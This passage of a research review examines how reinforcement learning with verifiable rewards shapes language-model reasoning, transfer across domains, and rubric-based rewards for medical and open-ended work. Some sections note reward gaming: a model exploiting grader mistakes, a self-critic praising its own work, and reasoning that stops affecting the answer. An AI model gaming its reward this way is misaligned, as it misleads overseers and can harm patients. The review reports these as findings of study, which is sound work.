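These figures probably overstate the base model's ability. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. In Zhang's experiment, the base model also averaged 9.4 different final answers in 16 attempts, compared with 8.0 after training, which gave it more chances to guess correctly. A fairer test would also mark the reasoning. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) cites studies that did this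 and reached more favourable conclusions about RLVR.

Whether reinforcement learning creates "new" abilities matters little for the selection account. Models are mostly judged on a single answer, both by users and in benchmarks, so a task on which reliability doubles will look like a strength. The question matters more for what developers can hope to achieve. If reinforcement learning only makes existing successes more frequent, it cannot give a model an ability that was entirely missing after pretraining.

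### Sharpening and task rewards

The sharpening hypothesis holds that reinforcement learning only concentrates probability on answers that were already likely under the model. If so, a developer might get the same result without a verifier. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) tested this by running the same training procedure with different rewards. One condition rewarded correct answers, and another rewarded answers according to how probable they were under the base model, whether or not they were correct.

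On easier mathematics, sharpening sometimes worked nearly as well as rewarding correct answers. When Mittal and colleagues stopped the sharpening early, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct scored 63.5% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, compared with about 67% when trained with rewards for correct answers. When they let the sharpening continue, the score fell to 19.6%. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so each extra token lowers it, and the model drifted towards answers that were too short. On harder competition problems, rewarding correct answers consistently worked better than every form of sharpening.

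Zhang and colleagues got a similar result without further training by sampling from the base model in a way that favoured its more probable answers. This improved scores on MATH-500 by 2.35 to 3.5 percentage points across three models, but gave no consistent gain on AIME. So the verifier contributes information, most clearly on difficult problems, where a model's most probable answer is often wrong.

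### A few decisions the base model would not make

Zhang's team then looked for the places in an answer where training makes a difference. They had the base model write each answer, but substituted the trained model's choice wherever the two models favoured different next tokens. These substitutions changed about 4% of tokens but recovered 90.5% of the improvement in pass@1.

The trained model nearly always opened with "Alright", and forcing the base model to do the same raised its score from 10.0% to 13.2%, about 35% of the gain from training. Later word choices added another 5.2 percentage points. In successful answers to 19 problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts, about three quarters of the changes were ordinary differences in wording, and words such as "Wait" that signal a pause were rare.

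The team also could not reproduce the benefit with a fixed rule. The trained model wrote "Wait" 5.7 times per answer, against 0.3 for the base model, which might suggest that it had learned to stop and reconsider. When the rule inserted "Wait" into the base model's answers, the score fell to 4.5%, so the timing evidently matters more than the word.

The mixed system also solved 67.5% of the problems at least once in 256 attempts, about six percentage points more than the trained model alone. The system needs both models at every token. Zhang and colleagues do not claim that training created solutions the base model could never find, but their result weakens one inference from the pass@k studies. A trained model can have learned useful choices even if its pass@256 is no better than the base model's, because it also loses some of the base model's variety.

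A reward for the final answer also doesn't guarantee that the answer depends on the written reasoning. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained a three-billion-parameter model on 40 puzzle tasks. They cut its reasoning short at different points to see whether the answer changed. In 19 of the 40 tasks, the answer depended less on the reasoning as training went on. On tasks where the reasoning hardly affected the answer by the end of training, a model trained to answer without reasoning improved about as much.

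### Why random rewards sometimes work

Rulin Shao and colleagues reported in *Spurious Rewards* (2025) that some models improve even when the reward does not favor correct answers. In Clay's account, the Qwen2.5-Math models got better at mathematics benchmarks with random or even incorrect rewards, and began to reason more often by writing code. The gains did not appear consistently in other model families.

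This means a higher score does not prove that the verifier taught the model something. Random rewards should favour right and wrong answers equally, so their effects should roughly cancel out. Rulin Shao's team suspected that the scores rose because of the limit on the size of updates, which might favour whatever the model already tends to do. If that tendency is useful, strengthening it will raise the score. Others have suggested that the test problems were in the training data, or that accurate models produce fewer wrong answers for a random reward to reinforce.

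Clay and colleagues repeated the experiment with different training questions. Training with random rewards on 100 mathematics problems improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B. With 10,000 varied prompts, the model barely improved on one mathematics test and got worse on another. They also tried OLMo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. With 100 mathematics problems, its score on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, dropped from 86% to about 32%, while its general knowledge and ability to follow instructions declined little. With varied prompts, its performance collapsed in all three areas.

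They explain this by the breadth of the questions and the strength of the model's prior habits, arguing that a narrow set of questions reinforces what the model already does, which helps if those habits are good. But the experiment changed the number of prompts and their breadth together, so it can't separate their effects. A good starting score was also evidently not enough to make random rewards safe, since OLMo 3 was already answering 86% of the word problems correctly when training on mathematics damaged it.

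In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) use random rewards to investigate what a model is ready to learn. They trained two versions of OLMo 2, one from the end of general pretraining and one from slightly later, after the developers had begun to add carefully chosen data. Both versions trained on the same answers with the same random rewards. When the answers came from the later version, that version gained 13.7 percentage points on average and the earlier one gained 2.9. Since the answers and rewards were the same, the difference must come from the models.

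Because the problems were synthetic, leaked test answers are unlikely to explain the whole effect. In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and format the answer in a certain way. One version of the model started at 20.5% on real problems and reached 68.5% in its best run. Without the instruction, it never exceeded 23%. Some of the gain may therefore come from using a familiar procedure more consistently, or from formatting answers correctly, rather than from learning mathematics. The best runs are also unusual. In the experiment with identical answers, one run climbed from 13.5% to 80.0%, but the average gain in its group was 4.5 points.

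Verifiers are still useful. Mittal's comparison shows that correct rewards help where sharpening fails, and Clay and colleagues think random rewards help only in narrow training on models already strong in the subject. But because random rewards can also raise scores, comparing scores before and after training is weak evidence of what the check contributed. To measure that, a researcher needs a second run with random rewards.

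### Dependence on the starting success rate

Clay and colleagues directly tested how much a model must already be able to do for training to work. They rewarded models only for producing an exact film quote that begins "life is like a box of chocolates", and gave no reward for a close match.

| Model | Success before training | Success after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% |
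| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The largest model learned nothing from reinforcement learning alone, because it never produced the line and so never received a reward. After imitation training raised the rate at which it produced the line to 42.8%, reinforcement learning raised that rate to 100%. The model was able to learn the line, but it needed an example first.

A film quotation is an artificial task, so the team also tried a single AIME problem. Another Qwen model solved it 3.92% of the time at first and 10.2% after training with a right-or-wrong reward. When a second model gave partial credit for five intermediate steps, the success rate rose to 92.2%. Clay and colleagues conclude that the limit lies in right-or-wrong rewards rather than in reinforcement learning itself. They are probably correct, but the experiment's conditions favoured the method. Someone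 had to know the solution well enough to identify its steps, and the model was trained and tested on the same problem. A version of the model that had been trained away from the answer until its success rate was 0% stayed at 0% even with partial credit, though it learned some of the intermediate steps.

There is also no fixed success rate above which training works. Success on the film quotation started at about 3.5% and became nearly perfect, while success on the AIME problem started slightly higher and reached only 10.2%. Even on the same task, two models that start with equal success rates can differ greatly in how much they learn. Mao and colleagues found that two versions of OLMo that both scored 3.5% on synthetic arithmetic reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs with rewards for correct answers.

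DeepSeek found the same dependence while developing R1. It first tried models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, which failed to improve meaningfully on AIME and tended to repeat themselves as their answers got longer. Models with 32 billion or more did improve, and DeepSeek concluded that reinforcement learning needs a sufficiently large base model. Yet in another experiment, Qwen2-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics, reached 22.3% on AIME 2024 after reinforcement learning, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-trained version. Suitable pretraining can apparently make up for some lack of size.

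### How developers can raise the starting rate

Pretraining is the most obvious way to give a model its first successes. In *DeepSeekMath*, DeepSeek continued pretraining a 1.3-billion-parameter model on 150 billion tokens of mathematics, and its score on GSM8K rose from 2.9% to 20.5%. On a problem of average difficulty for the model, a group of eight answers would contain at least one correct answer about 21% of the time before the extra pretraining and 84% afterwards. The choice of text mattered, since training on research papers alone brought no notable improvement.

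If a stronger model already has an ability, training a smaller model to imitate the stronger model's solutions may work better than reinforcement learning against an automatic check. DeepSeek gave a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, and it reached 47.0% on AIME 2024. The same base model scored 72.6% after it was trained to imitate solutions from R1.

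Cai and colleagues combined the two approaches. They measured how many attempts a model needed for each problem. They then picked 10 problems that it solved only after many attempts and 10 that were slightly too hard for it to solve in 256 attempts, showed it a teacher model's worked solutions, and returned to reinforcement learning on problems of suitable difficulty. After three such rounds on five models, pass@256 was on average 9.8 percentage points above the base models, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. This is good evidence that post-training can extend what a model can solve, but poor evidence that a check alone can do so, because the teacher's solutions supplied information that right-or-wrong rewards don't contain.

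The selection account's first premise, about tasks that are easy to check automatically, therefore needs a qualification. A right-or-wrong check will train the skill only if the model sometimes succeeds. Developers can use more computing power to run more attempts, which makes a success more likely. For a 90% chance of at least one success, they need 8 attempts at a success rate of 25%, about 2,300 at 0.1%, and about 2.3 million at one in a million. Below some success rate, this practice is too expensive, and the developer needs better pretraining, worked examples, partial credit or easier problems to begin with.

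All of these are choices, and a defender of the selection account can reasonably count them as part of targeting. Most of them also require a person or model that already knows how to do the task. The difficulty account is strongest here, because some tasks may have a perfect verifier but nobody who can demonstrate a solution or say what progress towards one looks like.

Starting success rates also affect how to test the two accounts. If a model stays weak at a checkable task after heavy training, but its base model never solved the task in thousands of attempts, the failure is weak evidence about whether developers' choices matter among tasks they can train. It is more informative to compare tasks on which the base model succeeds about equally often, when the developer then trains only some of them. Mao's two versions of OLMo show that even this match is imperfect, so a researcher would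 have to repeat the comparison across many tasks.

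## How far training in one domain improves others

Researchers can train a model on mathematics alone and then test it on programming, planning or conversation. They use the term "transfer" for any change in performance on the untrained tasks. Transfer can be negative, in which case they usually call it forgetting. The selection account holds only if transfer is partial.

### Measuring transfer

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, put a number on transfer. For each benchmark they calculate the relative gain, which is the rise in score divided by the score before training. They average these gains over a group of benchmarks and compare the result with the average gain in mathematics:

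transferability index = (average relative gain on other tasks / average relative gain in mathematics) × 100

An index of 100 means the other tasks improved by the same percentage as mathematics did. A negative index means they got worse. Huan and colleagues calculate one index for other kinds of reasoning, such as programming, science questions and planning, and another for tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions.

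They first surveyed more than 20 open reasoning models. For most of the models that did well in mathematics, the gains had not transferred to other domains, but models trained by reinforcement learning consistently had higher indices than those trained by imitation. The models differed in many other ways, so the team then ran a controlled experiment, training two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems. One copy imitated solutions written by a larger model, Qwen3-32B. The other learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct final answers.

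| Test | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval (spotting false answers) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

The copy trained by reinforcement learning and the copy trained by imitation both became much better at mathematics, but the imitation copy became much worse at other tasks. On tasks that need little reasoning, the index was +29.3 for reinforcement learning and −41.2 for imitation.

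The scores are better evidence than the index, because a low starting score inflates relative gains. Most of the +29.3 comes from one test of answering questions about a conversation, where the score rose from 10.0 to 28.2. The other three tests alone would give an index of about 5. For other kinds of reasoning, Huan and colleagues report indices of 79.6 for reinforcement learning and 68.6 for imitation, but the scores in the same table give about 84 and 86, which reverses the order. Both indices depend on a planning test, ACPBench, on which they scored the base model at 10.7. Ziheng Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) scored the same model at 54.3 on that test in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. Using their score would reduce the index for reinforcement learning to about 14.

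To look for an explanation, Huan's team measured how far training had shifted each model's internal activity from that of the base model. The shift was smaller after reinforcement learning than after imitation, at 8.5 compared with 19.2 on mathematics. But on tasks that need little reasoning, where imitation did the most harm, the shifts were almost the same (36.9 and 38.2), so the size of the shift can't be the whole explanation.

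### Whether the advantage comes from the data

Reinforcement learning may not cause the broader transfer attributed to it. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual comparison gives imitation training much less data. In their experiments, a model trained with reinforcement learning made eight attempts at each question, while one trained with standard imitation saw a single correct solution.

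Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on 12 general reasoning tasks. Reinforcement learning raised the average score from 33.8 to 43.8, and imitating one solution per question did less well. Imitation came close with about 39,000 solutions, to match the number of correct attempts in reinforcement learning, and generalised about as well with about 138,000, to match all the attempts, including the wrong ones. Wrong solutions may help because they still contain some correct steps.

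The source of the solutions also mattered. In the best mixture, 90% came from the model trained with reinforcement learning and 10% from Qwen3-14B. A model trained to imitate this mixture did better on general reasoning than the one trained with reinforcement learning. When the team repeated the experiment on Qwen3-8B-Base, the best mixture was half from each source, and imitating it roughly matched reinforcement learning, at 42.6 to 42.5. Imitating solutions from Qwen3-14B alone gave 39.7.

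Hou and colleagues think that larger collections of solutions help because they include rare methods. They had a language model label the methods in the solutions, and it identified 138. Models trained on more solutions per question used the rarer methods more often on general tasks, and solved more questions with them. This explanation is reasonable, and it shows that imitation doesn't have to be narrow. But at least half of the best training material came from a model that had already been trained by reinforcement learning, so imitation was partly passing on what reinforcement learning had found.

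Some of what researchers record as transfer or forgetting is probably a change in how reliably the model answers in the right format. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question, Qwen2.5-7B scored 9.2 before training, 45.7 after reinforcement learning, and 1.1 after imitating one Qwen3-14B solution per question. Blind guessing would score about 10, so a model that scores 1.1 has probably stopped answering in the format that the marking program accepts, whatever its knowledge of the subject. MMLU-Pro and two other tests account for about eight of the ten points that reinforcement learning added to the average score.

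### Domains that pretraining covered poorly

Transfer may also depend on a model's pretraining data. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) built Guru, a set of 92,000 training examples covering mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation and reasoning about tables. According to MBZUAI's *What reinforcement learning can teach language models about reasoning*, the team trained two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, on 3,000 examples from each domain separately and on all six together. Training in one domain could help a second more than training in the second helped the first.

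The Guru team concluded that in mathematics, code and science, which pretraining covers well, reinforcement learning mostly brings out knowledge the model already has. In domains that are rare in pretraining, it is more likely to build new reasoning ability. If so, training on mathematics can bring out a good deal of programming skill, but the model has much less existing knowledge of simulation or logic puzzles to draw on, so those would need their own training. Developers' choices about what to train on would then matter most for tasks that people seldom write about.

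### Separating the prompts from the reward

Models usually get their reward from a verifier when trained on mathematics and from a reward model when trained for conversation, so comparing the two changes both the training domain and the source of the reward. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, varied these separately. Each run trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts, with the same algorithm and number of passes. The prompts were competition mathematics, questions from many subjects with known answers, or ordinary chat requests, such as a teacher asking for help with a science project. For questions with known answers, the reward came from either a verifier or a reward model that never saw the answers. Chat requests have no correct answer, so their reward always came from the reward model.

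The table gives the scores before and after training. Arena-Hard measures conversational ability by having another model compare each answer with one from an early version of GPT-4.

| Prompts and reward | MATH500 | AIME 2024–2026 | HumanEval (programming) | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, verifier | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 65.8 |
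| Many subjects, verifier | 77.6 | 12.1 | 84.2 | 65.9 |
| Many subjects, reward model | 78.6 | 11.4 | 78.0 | 73.7 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 79.4 |

The choice of training domain made little difference to the model's mathematics and programming scores. Chat training raised the MATH500 score almost as much as training on verified mathematics did, though only 4.4% of the chat requests concerned mathematics or statistics. Training on mathematics raised the programming score by 24 points, though the prompts contained almost no programming. Training on verified mathematics kept a small lead only on AIME, the hardest test. That lead could be due to chance, because when Yin and colleagues repeated a different run with a new random seed, its AIME score changed by 1.5 points.

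Conversation, by contrast, improved most when training combined open-ended prompts with a reward model to score the responses. On mathematics prompts, replacing the verifier with a reward model raised the Arena-Hard score by only 1.6 points, perhaps because one correct solution to a problem is rarely much better than another. More verified questions didn't help either. General-Reasoner-4B, which other researchers had trained on 46 times as many prompts, scored 65.0.

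Yin and colleagues found that this gap remained when they adjusted for the length and formatting of answers, and when they replaced the judge with Gemini 3.8 Flash, which gave every model lower scores. It also appeared in Qwen3-8B-Base, which scored 69.0 after training on verified mathematics and 85.1 after chat training.

Even so, the rise from 26.5 to 64.2 after verified mathematics looks like a lot of transfer to conversation. Part of it may come from learning to finish an answer, since the base model ran into the length limit on 25.6% of the Arena-Hard prompts and the model trained on verified mathematics did so on only 3.2%. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which could already hold a conversation, rose from 26.0 to just 27.2 after verified mathematics, but to 45.9 after chat training. This suggests that training on mathematics gives a base model some general assistant habits but adds little after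 that. However, Llama also gained only 3.2 points on MATH500, so there was less improvement to transfer.

Training on chat requests reduced the share of MATH500 answers with faulty reasoning from 26.6% to about 20%. Formatting errors were rare throughout, so better formatting doesn't explain the large gain in mathematics. Yin and colleagues suggest that the reward model may have learned to recognise correct reasoning. Another possibility is that almost any training brings out mathematical ability that Qwen acquired in pretraining. That would fit the speed of the gains, since 1,000 chat prompts were enough to raise the MATH500 score to 76.4, and the earlier finding that some Qwen models improve even with random rewards. However, Yin's comparison has no run with random rewards to measure this effect. The programming gains are harder to interpret because HumanEval scores after one pass through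 the prompts ranged from 7.3 to 73.2 across four runs. The team attributes this range mostly to how quickly the model learned the answer format in each run.

If the pattern holds for larger models, it matters little whether developers train on mathematics or code, because either will improve both. This counts against explanations that attribute a model's strength in programming specifically to the money companies make from it. Whether developers train on open-ended conversation matters much more, as the selection account predicts. But the difficulty account can also explain the gap, because conversation improved only with a reward model, and building one required collecting human preferences.

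Developers can train one model to do well at both mathematics and chat. A model trained on half mathematics and half chat prompts, with one reward model for both, scored 78.6 on MATH500 and 76.6 on Arena-Hard. Training on verified mathematics first and chat second raised those scores to 83.2 and 80.3, but took twice as much training. In the reverse order, the score on AlpacaEval, another conversation test, rose from 4.3 to 61.2 after chat training, then fell to 52.2 after training on verified mathematics.

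### The same training with opposite effects

Ziheng Cheng's team found a less orderly pattern. They used the same reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT on 48,000 mathematics problems from Huan's project. Each model made about 1.6 million attempts.

| Test | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 75.5 | 87.4 | 80.9 | 82.9 |
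| CodeContests (programming) | 21.0 | 23.6 | 24.4 | 21.0 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 50.0 | 63.5 | 76.5 | 68.1 |
| ToolUse (calling software tools) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |

Gemma's and Qwen's scores moved in opposite directions on eight of the 14 benchmarks outside mathematics, though some of these changes were small. Gemma had already been trained to follow instructions and Qwen had not, so the difference may come from this earlier training rather than the model family. Gemma also learned much less mathematics from the same problems.

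Cheng's results for Qwen also conflict with Huan's. After reinforcement learning, the same base model got slightly better at following instructions and spotting false answers in Huan's experiment, but its scores on the same two tests fell by nearly seven points each in Cheng's. Reinforcement learning evidently doesn't prevent forgetting as reliably as Huan's results suggested.

Adding 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's mathematics training raised its CodeContests score from 23.6% to 30.2%. Its AIME 2024 score also rose, from 33.1% to 46.2%. If that result is repeatable, the coding problems improved mathematics more than coding, at least in percentage points.

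A model's score can fall even when it hasn't lost the ability being tested. In one tool-use question, the user asked for five facts about axolotls, with their sources. The base model made a single correct tool call. After mathematics training, Qwen made the same call, but then invented the rest of the exchange and repeated the call, so the answer was marked wrong.

### How training reweights strategies

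Ziheng Cheng and colleagues compared Qwen's solutions before and after mathematics training. They collected 16 answers per question from each model on 240 questions, and used another language model to group the answers by strategy. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training. On one programming question, eight of the base model's answers used binary search (repeatedly halving a sorted list), six compared pairs one by one, and two used a third method. After training, all 16 used binary search.

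In 12.7% of its answers, the trained model used strategies that the base model hadn't shown. These strategies weren't necessarily new, because one that the base model uses 5% of the time has about a 44% chance of not appearing in its 16 answers.

These findings led the team to a two-stage theory. The model first picks a strategy for the problem and then carries it out, so the probability of an answer is the probability of picking the strategy multiplied by the probability of reaching that answer with it. When a strategy works on the training problems, reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to pick it, and this preference spreads to other tasks. For a single training problem, the theory gives

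new probability on another task ∝ old probability on that task × r^c

where r is the factor by which training changed the strategy's probability on the training problem. The exponent c measures the overlap between the two tasks, meaning how similarly the model represents them internally. With many training problems, their effects multiply.

Suppose a model can solve problems either by algebra or by searching through cases. On a training problem, it used algebra 25% of the time before training and 75% afterwards, so the odds of algebra rose ninefold, from 1:3 to 3:1. On another task, it used algebra 40% of the time before training. If the overlap is 1, the odds on this task also rise ninefold, and algebra's share goes to 86%. If the overlap is 0.5, the odds rise threefold, and the share goes to 67%. If the overlap is zero, it stays at 40%.

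Whether this helps depends on what the second task requires. With full overlap, the chance of picking the right strategy rises from 40% to 86% if only algebra works there, but falls from 60% to 14% if only search works, in which case the model appears to have forgotten something. A large overlap therefore makes a large effect likely, whether good or bad. Under this theory, the same training can also affect two models differently, because they start with different preferences and differ in which tasks they treat as similar.

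Imitation reinforces only the strategies the teacher demonstrated, whereas reinforcement learning promotes every strategy that works on the training problems and keeps the base model's preferences among them. When Cheng's team had both models imitate mathematics solutions from Qwen3-32B, Gemma got worse on all 14 outside benchmarks, while Qwen got worse on ten and improved on four. The teacher's strategies were probably closer to Qwen's own. The theory also fits Hou's results, since a larger number of solutions demonstrates more strategies. But format again explains part of the decline. After imitation, both models scored zero on HaluEval, which requires yes-or-no answers, and a model that had only lost knowledge would still get some right by guessing.

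Reweighting the strategies a model already has can also explain why training sometimes raises pass@k for large k and sometimes lowers it. Pass@1024 depends mostly on problems that the model solves about once in a thousand attempts. If training raises the success rate on a problem from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, the chance of solving it within 1,024 attempts rises from about 10% to nearly 100%. If training suppresses the only strategy that works, the model stops solving the problem within 1,024 attempts and the score falls.

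In the BoxNet task, a model must plan how to move coloured boxes to their targets. The task comes from Reasoning Gym, a collection of practice environments for reinforcement learning. Mathematics training raised the share of BoxNet problems Qwen solved in one attempt (pass@1) from 3.8% to 9.9%, and the share it solved at least once in 1,024 attempts (pass@1024) from 34% to 51%. The training contained no box-moving, so this is a cross-domain gain. Gemma's pass@1 fell from 9.1% to 7.3%, but its pass@1024 rose from 16% to 30%, because it succeeded less often on problems it could already solve and occasionally solved others.

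Training can make a model worse at some problems even within the trained domain. One CodeContests problem asks for the sum of the differences between all pairs in a long list. The base Qwen model solved it in 375 of 1,024 attempts. The version trained on mathematics and code never solved it, because every program it wrote was too slow. On another problem, about switching on lamps, the base model never succeeded, while the trained version succeeded 74 times.

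The changes on AIME are much weaker evidence. Qwen's pass@1024 fell from 90.0% to 83.3% on the 2024 exam and rose from 76.7% to 83.3% on the 2025 exam, but these changes depend on only four problems. On three of them, the more successful model was right at most three times in 1,024 attempts, while blind guessing would be right about once.

The theory plausibly explains transfer, but mostly after the fact. Cheng's team did not measure the overlap between real tasks, so a developer can't yet use the formula to predict which abilities will suffer. The theory also assumes a fixed stock of strategies and a fixed internal representation of each task. It can show that reweighting those strategies is enough to produce the observed patterns, but not that this is all real training does.

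Transfer to other domains is also harder to forecast than gains in the trained domain. The team fitted curves to the first 200 steps of training and used them to predict scores up to step 350. The predictions were accurate on mathematics tests and less accurate on programming and planning.

### From small models to frontier systems

All these experiments used open models with between 3 and 32 billion parameters. Researchers can start from a known open model, change one thing and measure the effect, which outsiders can't do with frontier systems, the most capable models. The results therefore establish that training on mathematics can improve or harm performance on tasks the model wasn't trained on, but they can't establish how large either effect is in GPT-6 Astra or Claude.

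Yin's results may not hold for frontier models, which are much larger. On Arena-Hard, chat training beat training on verified mathematics by 15.2 points with 4 billion parameters and by 16.1 with 8 billion. Doubling the size didn't reduce the gap, but two small models are a poor basis for predicting the gap at that scale. Yin's models also answered in a single turn, without extended reasoning, whereas developers train frontier models on long tasks with tools. Skills such as keeping track of a plan or recovering from an error might transfer more widely than the skills needed for a competition problem, but these experiments didn't test them.

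Frontier developers also train on many domains at once. Yin's mixed runs suggest that a model can then keep its gains in mathematics and add most of the gains in conversation. In Cheng's theory, a strategy that is useless for mathematics can survive if it earns reward on other tasks in the mixture, but a strategy needed only for tasks outside the mixture may be lost. Broad training may therefore make a model's performance more even across the tasks that developers cover while leaving gaps elsewhere.

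Outsiders rarely know which tasks a developer left out of training, so they can't tell transfer from direct practice. A developer could measure transfer by removing one domain from a training run and changing nothing else. If the model's score in that domain hardly fell, the decision to train on it had made little difference to the model's capability profile. Outsiders can run this experiment only on models whose training data and code are public.

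## Rewards for work that has no automatic check

A verifier can check mathematics and code, but much professional work, such as medical advice, legal opinions and research reports, has no answer key or test suite. If developers can still build reliable rewards for such work, the need for an automatic check is only temporary. The oldest substitute is a reward model trained on people's preferences, like the one that improved conversation in Yin's experiments. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) warns that reward models tend to overvalue superficial features such as length and formatting. Developers have since tried rubrics that a model uses to grade answers, models that critique their own answers, and rewards based on the probability a model assigns to a reference answer.

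### From a rubric to a reward

Gunjal's team trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 20,000 medical questions, in five steps:

1. A strong model reads each question together with a reference answer and writes a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria. It labels each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall, meaning a mistake to avoid.
2. The model in training writes 16 answers to the question.
3. A judge, GPT-4o-mini, decides which criteria each answer meets.
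4. The reward is the total weight of the criteria met, divided by the total weight of all the criteria. Essential criteria weigh 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and avoided pitfalls 0.9.
5. GRPO compares the 16 rewards and updates the model.

An answer key is the special case of a rubric with one criterion.

One question in the dataset is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150 because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. A short, cautious answer might recommend 150 mEq and explain why. A longer one might go through the patient's values, say that they call for care, then calculate 780 mEq and recommend giving all of it.

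| Criterion | Weight | Cautious answer | Full-dose answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 1.0 | – | 1.0 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq | 1.0 | 1.0 | – |
| Explains why treatment starts with a partial correction | 0.7 | 0.7 | – |
| Shows the calculation, then notes the lower, safer dose | 0.7 | – | – |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | – | 0.7 |
| Says that the values show severe acidity and call for caution | 0.3 | – | 0.3 |
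| Mentions the risk of correcting too fast | 0.9 | 0.9 | – |
| Total | 5.3 | 2.6 | 2.0 |

The cautious answer scores 2.6 / 5.3, or 0.49, and the full-dose answer scores 0.38. But the full-dose answer meets half of the fourth criterion by showing the calculation. If a lenient judge gives it credit for that criterion, its reward rises to 0.51, and training will favour the answer that could harm the patient.

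In a second version of the method, the judge uses the whole rubric to give one overall mark from 1 to 10. This worked better than adding up weights. The team tested it on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a medical benchmark that OpenAI released in 2025. A model trained on the judge's overall marks without a rubric scored 23.9%. When the judge could see a reference answer, the trained model scored 31.7%, and with rubrics derived from reference answers it scored 35.9%. So the reference answer accounted for more of the improvement than the rubric did. Rubrics written by physicians did about as well, at 34.8%, but rubrics that a model wrote without a reference answer reached only 32.0%. The method therefore still depends on a person who knows a good answer or a stronger model that can produce one.

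### How HealthBench turns physicians' criteria into a score

HealthBench contains 5,000 conversations and about 48,000 criteria written by clinicians. *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) reproduces a conversation with a ten-criterion rubric, in which an emergency physician asks about new guidelines for cardiac arrest. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) describes the scoring. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, with negative values for faults. A model grades the answer against each criterion, and the score is the sum of the points for those that apply, divided by the total of all the positive points. If a rubric has criteria worth 10, 5 and −8 points, an answer that meets the first, misses the second and commits the fault scores (10 − 8) / 15, or 13%. The benchmark score is the average over all conversations,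 with a negative average counted as zero.

Physicians also graded HealthBench answers against 34 criteria that apply to many conversations, so that others could check the model grader. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) repeated this check with GPT-4.1 on 3,000 answers and obtained a macro-F1 of 0.707, almost the same as the 0.709 originally reported. Macro-F1 combines how well the grader recognises criteria that were met and criteria that weren't, and a perfect grader would get 1. The grader is useful, but it makes enough mistakes that a model in training could exploit them.

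### Models that critique their own answers

The Chinese company Moonshot AI combined verifiers with self-grading in *Kimi K2* (2025), its report on the model of that name. The procedure is roughly this:

1. The model attempts some tasks that a program can mark, such as competition programming, and others that it can't. Kimi gives writing a research report as a typical example of the second kind.
2. A verifier supplies the reward for the checkable tasks.
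3. For the others, the model acts as a critic and grades its own answers against a rubric. The grade becomes the reward.
4. The critic keeps learning during training. According to *kimi K2*, an online summary, results on the checkable tasks serve to anchor its more subjective judgements.

The last step is meant to stop the model from learning to praise its own work, as DeepSeek's proof-writing model had tended to do. But it relies on the critic's skill transferring between tasks, and a critic that has learned to recognise correct programs may still judge research reports poorly.

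*Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) tested self-grading on TextCraft-Synth, a text-based crafting game. A model with 4 billion parameters wrote a rubric for each subtask, graded itself, and succeeded 72.3% of the time. When a much larger Kimi model wrote and applied the rubrics, the success rate was 73.1%, a difference within the noise between runs. Training the small model to write rubrics that agreed with verified outcomes raised its success rate to 74.8%. Self-grading can apparently replace a larger outside judge, at least in this game. But the best result depended on having a program that can check whether the player crafted the right item, and open-ended work has no such check.

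### Rewards from the probability of a reference answer

The third method needs a reference answer but no judge. The model writes out its reasoning, then a program adds the reference answer after it and reads off the probability the model gives each of the answer's tokens. Training reinforces reasoning that makes the reference answer more probable. The reward can be the probability of the whole answer or the logarithm of that probability.

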